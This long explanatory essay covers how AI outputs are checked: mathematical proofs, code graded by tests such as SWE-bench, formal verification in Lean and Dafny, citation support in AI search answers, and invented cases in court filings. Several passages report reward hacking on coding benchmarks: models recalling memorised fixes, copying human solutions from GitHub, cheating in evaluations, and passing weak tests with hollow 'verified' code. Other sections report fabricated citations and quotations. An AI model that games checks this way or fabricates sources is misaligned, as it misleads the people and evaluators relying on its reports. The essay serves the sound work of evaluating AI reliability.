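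Readers of research mathematics have not yet benefited much. In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil had the best results for correctness, but reviewers gave a third of its solutions negative average scores for exposition. In June, one referee had said a correct proof had its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another found a proof hard to check line by line because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Poor exposition thus makes checking slower and less reliable, even when the mathematics is right.

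### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A translator writes its text after the solver has finished, so the written steps are not the ones that produced the answer. This does not matter for a proof, because if every step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true however its author came to believe it. Mathematicians often reach a result through examples and guesses, then write a deduction that leaves them out. Cole found his factors by searching for two squares, but his audience needed only the multiplication to check them.

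Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones it relied on matters more when they support a conclusion without proving it, as in Park and colleagues' moral scenarios. A model can describe an image accurately, mention some sensible considerations and conclude that the behaviour is unacceptable, when equally sensible considerations would support the opposite verdict. A reader deciding whether to rely on that verdict needs to know what it was based on. If the model was swayed by a detail it left out, checking the written reasons will not reveal this.

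A single derivation can contain both deductions that a reader can check and claims given without proof. Most of ProofCouncil's argument for problem 8 consisted of deductions that a referee could check regardless of how the model had found them. But the argument also included a "fact" that was missing from the literature, with no deduction to check, so the referees could only try to prove it themselves or take the model's word for it.

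## Code that passes its tests: executable checks on AI-written software

Anyone who receives a program can check it by running it, without reading the code. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A computer can run thousands of tests and, unlike a person reading a long derivation, doesn't get tired. But a test covers only the inputs and requirements that its author included.

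### What a passed test establishes

Suppose an AI model has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the only test is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The tester can close this hole by also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. The wording of this requirement matters, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

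| Output | In order | Same numbers, ignoring repeats | Same numbers, each equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

A tester who ignored repeats would accept a function that drops one of the 3s. Only the correct output meets both the first and last requirements.

Even with the right requirements, passing tests leaves some doubt about untested inputs. If a function fails on a share r of inputs, the chance that it passes n tests on randomly chosen inputs is (1 − r)^n. For r = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this is about 5%. If the function passes all 1,000 tests, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three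 million tests without a failure.

The limit applies only to inputs of the kind the tester sampled. If all 1,000 lists contained only positive numbers, the function could still fail on every list with a negative number. The rule also can't make up for a missing requirement. The function that returns an empty list would pass any number of tests that check only the order.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

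Developers of real software usually write tests by hand for the cases they have in mind, so the rule of three doesn't apply. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses such tests to grade AI models on problems from real projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The benchmark takes a bug report or similar request that the developers of a public Python project have already resolved, along with their solution and its tests.
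2. The model receives the report and the project's code as it was before the fix. It does not see the tests.
3. The model changes the code. Programmers call a set of changes a patch.
4. The benchmark runs two groups of tests on the patched code. One group fails on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken something else.
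5. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Some of the original tasks were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of programming ability. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Developers write tests to check their own fix, which is easier than writing tests that separate every correct fix from every wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. A correct patch converts the password to text first, in case someone has stored it as a number. The tests used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

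Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write stronger tests. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches from thirty leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

These scores give a rough false acceptance rate for the original tests. The top system passed them on 394 of the 500 tasks, but passed the stronger tests on only 311. If the stronger tests were right about every patch, the system wrote 189 wrong patches and the original tests accepted 83 of them, or 44%. This is much higher than the 20% because that figure is a share of the accepted patches, most of which were correct.

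The stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected them and found that tests in 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected those tests before reporting the results.

Earlier audits found fewer errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two, in which 7.8% and 12.75% of passing patches were wrong. The lower figure comes from running all of the projects' own tests on 877 passing patches, 68 of which failed (Wu, Feng and colleagues, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). The same audit compared the patches with the developers' fixes on new inputs and found suspicious differences in 260. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. More tests could not settle those cases, because nobody had written down exactly what the software should do.

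### Right fixes that fail

OpenAI's February 2026 audit looked for the opposite mistake. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. OpenAI had chosen tasks that models often failed, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of its 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks had problems, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

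In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned. A correct patch that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad because they covered behavior the bug report didn't describe. One report about the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

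A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall fixes or task descriptions in detail. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the name from Django's release history.

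OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

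The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed many broken ones, even if it solved every sound one.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A software project's maintainers decide which patches to merge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice studied whether code that passes tests is good enough to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four that had passed. The tasks had originally taken the maintainers an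 average of 1.3 hours.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

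Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so METR's "half" shows a specification gap rather than how often tests accept buggy code. Maintainers want code they can read and change later, but the tests check only how it behaves.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later models may do better.

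### When passing becomes the goal

Tests provide weaker evidence when a model is selected for passing them. Developers often train models by rewarding code that passes, and programming agents run tests, revise their code and try again. A model can pass by doing the task, but it can also store the expected answers, change the tests or find somebody else's solution.

Using tests to choose a function can weaken the evidence they provide, even if the model does nothing dishonest. A sorting function that fails on 0.3% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If a model writes 20 such functions, each failing on different inputs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The 95% confidence from the rule of three holds only if the tests played no part in choosing the function.

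Wu and colleagues measured this effect on 449 programming tasks. An AI system wrote tests from the bug reports, two models revised their patches to pass those tests, and the patches were then run against hidden tests. Before revision, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches that passed the AI-written tests failed the hidden ones, as did 33.0% of GPT-4o's. After revision, these rates rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. Revision still helped somewhat, because the two models together produced 17 more patches that passed both sets of tests. But they also produced 27 more that passed only the AI-written tests.

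Outright cheating is harder to measure. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions "many cases" of GPT-5 cheating in METR's evaluation but gives no rate. In METR's first study of mergeability, the agent found the human solution on GitHub several times, and METR excluded those attempts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories.

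The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe an early program-repair benchmark in which some tasks were to fix the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. The benchmark also used the patched interpreter to help score the tests, so a bad patch could affect its own grade.

Keeping the final tests hidden helps, as long as nobody uses their results to choose the next patch. Having an AI model write new tests is less reliable, because a model that misreads a bug report can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines AI-written tests by running them on many correct and incorrect patches. In the results that Wu and colleagues cite, the best system's tests failed on the old code and passed on the official fix in 59% of tasks, but classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9%. The second standard is strict, since one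 misclassified patch counts as failure, but the gap shows that reproducing a bug is much easier than recognising every bad fix.

### Proving that code works on every input

A proof can cover all inputs at once. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer can state what a function must achieve, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the code achieves it. For sorting, the specification takes two lines after the function's name:

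```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The first `ensures` line requires the output b to be sorted from smallest to largest. The second requires b to contain the same numbers as the input a, each the same number of times. If the verifier accepts the code, the function meets both requirements for every list, including those a tester might forget. Verus similarly verifies Rust programs, and Lean uses the same kernel to check proofs about programs as it does for mathematics.

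The verifier often needs hints, such as a loop invariant, which is a fact that stays true each time the program repeats a step. For one simple sorting method, the invariant is that after k rounds the first k numbers are in order. The benchmark DafnyBench removes such hints from 782 programs and asks a model to restore them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the best result in the original study as about 68% and the result of a later re-evaluation as about 89%. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) reported 92.7%.

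Success rates are lower when the model has to write more than hints. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 produced verified code for 76.4% of one set of tasks in Dafny, but for only 30.7% in Verus. Going from a written problem to a verified Rust program is harder still. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), a system built on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on 687 competition problems, and the paper cites 5.5% for GPT-5.5. Stronger models have since come out, so current rates are probably higher.

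### A verified compression program

AI agents have also verified a complete working program. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, to Lean. The converted version, lean-zip, passed zlib's test suite, and the AI proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original data.

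This theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so a program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. Tests are still useful after a proof because one that compared file sizes would catch such a program.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tried to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems, so that the attacker would not know the code was verified, and had a Claude agent attack it for a weekend. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. In 105 million runs it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside the proof.

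One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which nobody had verified. This code didn't check the file size an archive declared, so a 156-byte archive with an enormous declared size made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. The theorem about compression was still true, but its proof assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

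People have started to use AI provers on commercial-grade code too. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) verified parts of two cryptographic systems written in Rust. One AI prover completed the proofs of two theorems, each showing that a number computed by the program stays below a certain limit. Engineers still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants.

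Most AI-written software has no such proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can compile the Linux operating system, but nobody was formally verifying it.

### Who writes the specification, and how to test it

A specification can come from a person, an existing library or an AI model. Klaus and colleagues wrote some of their specifications by hand and took others from libraries of cryptographic definitions. In Vempaty and colleagues' system, one AI agent writes the specification and another writes the code.

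When AI does this work, "verified" can mean very little. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that generates Dafny code and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those contained any `ensures` line. For the rest, the verifier had proved properties such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about whether its answer is right. This happened because the earlier system put the expected answers in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs.

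Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose `ensures` lines do not refer to the separate specification. Still, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. If the verifier and the tests were working properly, the failing programs' specifications did not capture the problem's requirements.

One way to find such errors is to test the specification before relying on it. The tester turns it into a program and runs it on answers already known to be right or wrong, as in the table of sorting outputs. A good specification accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. A specification that requires only that the output be in order would fail this test, because it accepts the empty list. But the test catches a missing requirement only if one of the wrong answers violates it. If the tester tried only the empty list and lists that are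 out of order as wrong answers, nobody would notice that a specification ignores repeated numbers.

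## AI search answers: whether citations support the claims

Someone who asks an AI search tool why a city's refuse collectors are on strike can't write a specification for the answer, and no program can test it. But the tool can cite web pages by linking to them, and the reader can check whether each page states or implies the sentence beside its link. This property is called citation support. Most readers also want to know whether the sentence is true, which citation support doesn't establish because the page itself can be wrong.

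### How an answer gets its citations

A typical AI search tool searches the web with the user's question, or with queries that a language model bases on it. The tool gives the model text from some of the pages it finds, and the model writes an answer from that text and from what it learned in training. Links are added beside the answer's sentences either as the model writes them or afterwards.

A link can lead to a page that doesn't exist, if the model has made up a plausible address. The page can also exist but not contain the claim, or contain the claim but be a poor authority. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, Google's assistant Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. Some cited pages are AI-generated. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) mentions an audit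 by Allaham and Diakopoulos that put their share at about 16% across four AI search engines.

The tool may also have found the page only after the model wrote the claim. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) quotes Google's description of its models identifying more supporting pages while they generate a response. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by Van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that writes from retrieved pages. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

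A page found after a claim is written can still be good evidence, just as Cole's factors proved his claim regardless of how he found them. But a search for pages that agree with a sentence will often succeed even if the sentence is false. If a model wrote that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it could easily find a page to cite, because the myth is so common.

Outsiders usually can't tell which pages an answer came from. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* examined ChatGPT answers from July 2026 that credited 604 pages. Only five of those pages were among the 1,481 in the search results that ChatGPT exposed, probably because the exposed list came from just one of its searches.

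### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that later audits have adapted. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. Suppose a tool answers a question about a town library with four sentences and five citations, to pages A to E:

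| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1901 and moved in 1954. | A, B | A has the opening date, B the date of the move | yes |
| It holds 200,000 books. | C, D | C has this figure, D only the opening hours | yes |
| It is the largest library in the county. | E | E calls it "one of the largest" | no |
| Entry is free. | none | | no |

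Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count as correct, so precision is 60%. Pages A and B each support only half of the first sentence, but Liu and colleagues count both because together they support all of it. Page E supports part of the third sentence but doesn't count, because that sentence isn't fully supported.

A tool could raise its recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, but its precision would then be very low. Citing only one good page, for its safest sentence, would give it perfect precision but very low recall. Liu and colleagues wanted a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

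Neither recall nor precision measures whether the answer is true. If page C is out of date and the library now holds 150,000 books, the second sentence is false, but both scores stay the same.

### What the audits found up to 2025

Liu and colleagues collected answers from four AI search engines in February and March 2023, using 1,450 queries for each engine, and 34 people judged the citations. On average, 51.5% of the statements were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the statements they were attached to (precision). YouChat's recall was only 11%, and the other three engines averaged 65%.

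The judges still rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. The engines with the most precise citations tended to get the lowest ratings, although four engines are too few to establish a pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because those engines copy more from their sources. When they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, so its citations supported an answer about the wrong subject.

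*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a simpler test. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. For every excerpt, a Google search returned the right article in its first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrongly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited links that led to error pages. ChatGPT identified 134 articles wrongly but expressed doubt only 15 times. Few people use search tools this way, and the test measured whether a tool could find a known source, not whether its sources supported its claims.

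The EBU study was closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated 2,709 answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31%, including claims that did not appear on the cited page, missing sources, and false statements about where information came from. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of the references "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the claim. A month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told Yle that he was the current pope and cited the Wikipedia article about Yle.

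Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. The wording of the questions may have contributed. They asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own organisation where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC.

The EBU compared its results with a similar study the BBC had run six months earlier. The share of answers to the BBC with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, even though the earlier study had used paid versions of some assistants. The rate of sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for every assistant except Gemini, whose rate stayed at about 47%.

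### Working links, unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The models worked as deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, and an AI model judged whether each cited page supported the claim. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

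The share of claims supported by their citations fell as the agents did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with more material to combine is more likely to mix up its sources. If they are right, a report that looks well researched may need more checking than a short answer.

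Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are also correct more often than they are fully supported. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models. The audit used factual questions with known answers. Of 1,609 overviews, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim.

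A higher share of individual claims, 67%, were supported. The two figures are compatible because an overview contained about three claims on average. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, all three would be supported only about 30% of the time.

Oumi also compared two versions of Google's model on the same 158 questions. With the newer version, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, and those that were correct but had an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. In Webb's account, these are shares of all the answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but calculated that way they would be about 42% and 60%. An answer that repeated this error and cited the article would be slightly wrong even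 though its source supported it.

Source support was also a weak sign that an answer was correct. By Webb's figures, about 68% of the claims in correct overviews had support, compared with about half of those in incorrect ones. Finding that a claim is supported therefore multiplies the odds that its overview is correct by only about 1.4. Support and correctness can differ because an overview can accurately repeat an error from its source, or state a fact from the model's training and cite a page that lacks it.

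How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on news questions. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 cited sources second most often but ranked fifth for accuracy.

### Why the audits disagree

Estimates of citation support vary widely. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) estimate that sources supported 56.7% of the cited statements in AI Overviews on health questions. They also mention an audit of other topics in which 11% of claims lacked support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that research agents scored between 78% and 94% for citation accuracy on one benchmark, and that the best system on another scored 65% for citation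 quality.

Some of this variation comes from the questions and some from the scoring. Onweller and colleagues judged each claim against one page at a time, so two pages that each support half of a sentence would probably both fail. By that method the library answer would score 20% instead of 60%, because only page C supports a whole sentence. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though it may not have been meant to cover them all.

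Oumi checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page could count as unsupported. Google objected that the questions were not typical of real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies. The within-study comparisons show better sourcing in the BBC's answers, less citation support in Oumi's comparison of the two Google models, and a large drop in support when agents search more. It is less clear whether citation support in general has improved since 2023.

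### How often readers open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

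Google tends to show summaries for long queries and questions, which might lead to fewer clicks anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) accounted for query type and differences between people, and the gap in clicks on ordinary results remained. They don't claim that the summaries caused the gap, because the study was not an experiment.

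The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers counted clicks only on the first three cited links. They also had to rerun the searches in April, when the summaries may have cited different pages. Not every answer needs checking, and someone who wants to know how many countries will host the World Cup may reasonably accept the summary. But even if the true figure were several times higher, readers would still not open most of these citations.

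People report more clicking than Pew measured. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, July 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. ChatGPT users may well behave differently from Google users, but people who say they click on links may also do so only occasionally, whereas Pew counted what people did on each visit.

### Whether citations make people trust an answer more

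*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) compared answers with no citations, one citation and five citations. People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than those without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones.

The effect was small. The study's statistics imply that the number of citations accounts for less than 1% of the variation in about 3,000 ratings. Citations make readers slightly more likely to trust an answer, but they don't persuade most people who would otherwise doubt it.

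The experiment with random citations is less reassuring than it seems, because a random link may look wrong at a glance, such as a link to a football article under an answer about tax. Most of the unsupported citations in Onweller and colleagues' audit had working links to pages about the right subject, so a reader would have to open the page and look for the claim to notice the problem.

The name of the cited source may also affect trust. CJR quotes a BBC report which found that people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand such as the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. The BBC has an interest in this finding because false claims attributed to it can damage its reputation. Broadcasters in the EBU study also worried that made-up links to their sites could damage their reputations. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK pointed out that a dead link on a controversial topic could make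 it look as though NRK had quietly removed an article.

### Whether a few checkers can protect everyone

*Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) argues that people often can't verify a text without knowing where it came from, which is the basic case for citations. Citations can help even readers who don't check them. Liu and colleagues borrowed the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia, where an editor who opens a footnote and removes an unsupported sentence helps everyone who reads the article afterwards.

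This works less well for AI search because people don't all read the same text. A tool writes a new answer each time, so a correction to one answer may not help someone who asks the same question later. The Tow Center's researchers expected to get different results if they repeated their queries. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources and, in a handful of cases, clearly failed to answer consistently.

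Auditors can still check a sample and publish an error rate, which puts pressure on companies and helps users choose between tools. But readers can't use an error rate to determine whether the particular claim they are reading has support.

Citations can make an answer look checked when nobody has checked it. Pew's click data and the audits together make this a serious concern, although the measured effect on trust is small. Removing citations would be worse, because the minority of readers who do check would lose their starting point and auditors would have much less to examine. It is sensible to give an unopened citation little weight, and to open it when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with a medical decision or a court filing.

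### Making the check cheaper

Judges in the study by Liu and colleagues needed about four minutes to rate an answer and check its citations, far longer than most people would spend on a search. Much of this work is finding the relevant sentence on a long page. A tool can save readers that effort by linking to the exact passage or quoting it beside the claim.

Some products already point readers to specific text in a source. The most common kind of citation in Oumi's sample of AI Overviews was a link to a specific passage, and Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic service that identifies the exact characters in a source document. *Traceable Text* (2024) explores linking individual phrases of an AI-written summary to the matching phrases in the original.

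A program can also check a quotation by searching the cited page for the same words, which would catch a common error. Journalists in the EBU study found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained any. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader complaining of "drastic pay reductions", but the words in the cited BBC article were "savage pay cuts". Perplexity also included two quotations that appeared nowhere in the sources.

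A quotation can match its source and still mislead. A search for the quoted words would find a line from a satirical radio programme, or a politician's opinion that the answer presents as fact. Both occurred in the EBU study. Readers need to see who is speaking and some of the surrounding text.

*HoT* (2025) measured how much time highlighting saves. In each question, the model highlighted the facts its answer relied on, and people judged whether 240 answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right. With highlights they took about 47 seconds on average, nearly 25% less than without them. They already had the source text in front of them, so highlighting might save more time when readers would otherwise have to search a whole web page.

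Si and colleagues found that AI-written explanations can make checking faster without making it better. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids to checking an answer: the full document, passages that a search program picks out of it, and an AI model's explanation of whether the document supports the answer. Passages give readers evidence they can judge directly, whereas an explanation is another AI output that may be wrong.

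*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) places answers on a range from direct quotation to free paraphrase and measures how long people take to verify each sentence. Quotations are easy to compare with their source, but a tool that only quotes may not answer the question, as Bing Chat's answer about evolution showed. A tool can avoid this problem by writing freely and showing the supporting passages underneath. If a sentence combines information from several pages, for example to say that one country exports more steel than another, the passages can show both figures, but the reader still has to check that they cover the same year and measure the same thing.

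## Court filings with invented cases: when an easy check is skipped

Most readers of AI search answers don't open the sources, which matters little when the question is trivial. Lawyers have much stronger reasons to check. They support their arguments by citing earlier judgments, usually with the volume and page where each one appears, so anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes whether a judgment exists. A lawyer who signs a brief attests to having reviewed it and takes responsibility for its accuracy, according to *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Yet lawyers keep citing judgments that don't exist, even though opponents gain by exposing such mistakes and judges can fine or suspend the lawyers who make them.

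### From one case in New York to 2,334

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the two submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fakes instead of promptly correcting the record.

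In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes a few in which AI use was only alleged. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

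The latest figures will probably rise, because older cases are still being added. The legal data company Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, so Charlotin added 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions are older. Still, the decline is encouraging because AI use has become common. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use.

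Vaquill attributed 885 (59%) of the 1,492 American cases in its October count to people representing themselves and 587 (39%) to lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain invented cases that no one noticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that we see only instances where someone got caught and a court reported it. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

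### Two immigration lawyers and a "typographical error"

In *LNU v. Blanche*, three people who had been refused asylum asked the Ninth Circuit to review the decision. Their opening brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", neither of which exists, and attributed quotations to two real judgments that do not contain them.

Several people could have caught the invented cases. A law graduate without a licence wrote the legal argument. The firm banned AI and told its brief writers to check their own citations. Mike Singh Sethi, who signed the brief, and his colleague William Rounds admitted that they "do not normally vet citations" in such drafts. The government's lawyers didn't point out the invented cases in their answer either. Rounds found them only when preparing for the hearing.

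Sethi then told the court that the two citations were typographical errors, and offered to replace them with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Both cases are real, but neither supported the points about evidence for which he had cited the invented ones. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was "possible" someone had. Both men later accepted that AI was probably the source. Meanwhile, the court had found five more citations to invented cases in two of Sethi's other briefs, including "Eduardo" again.

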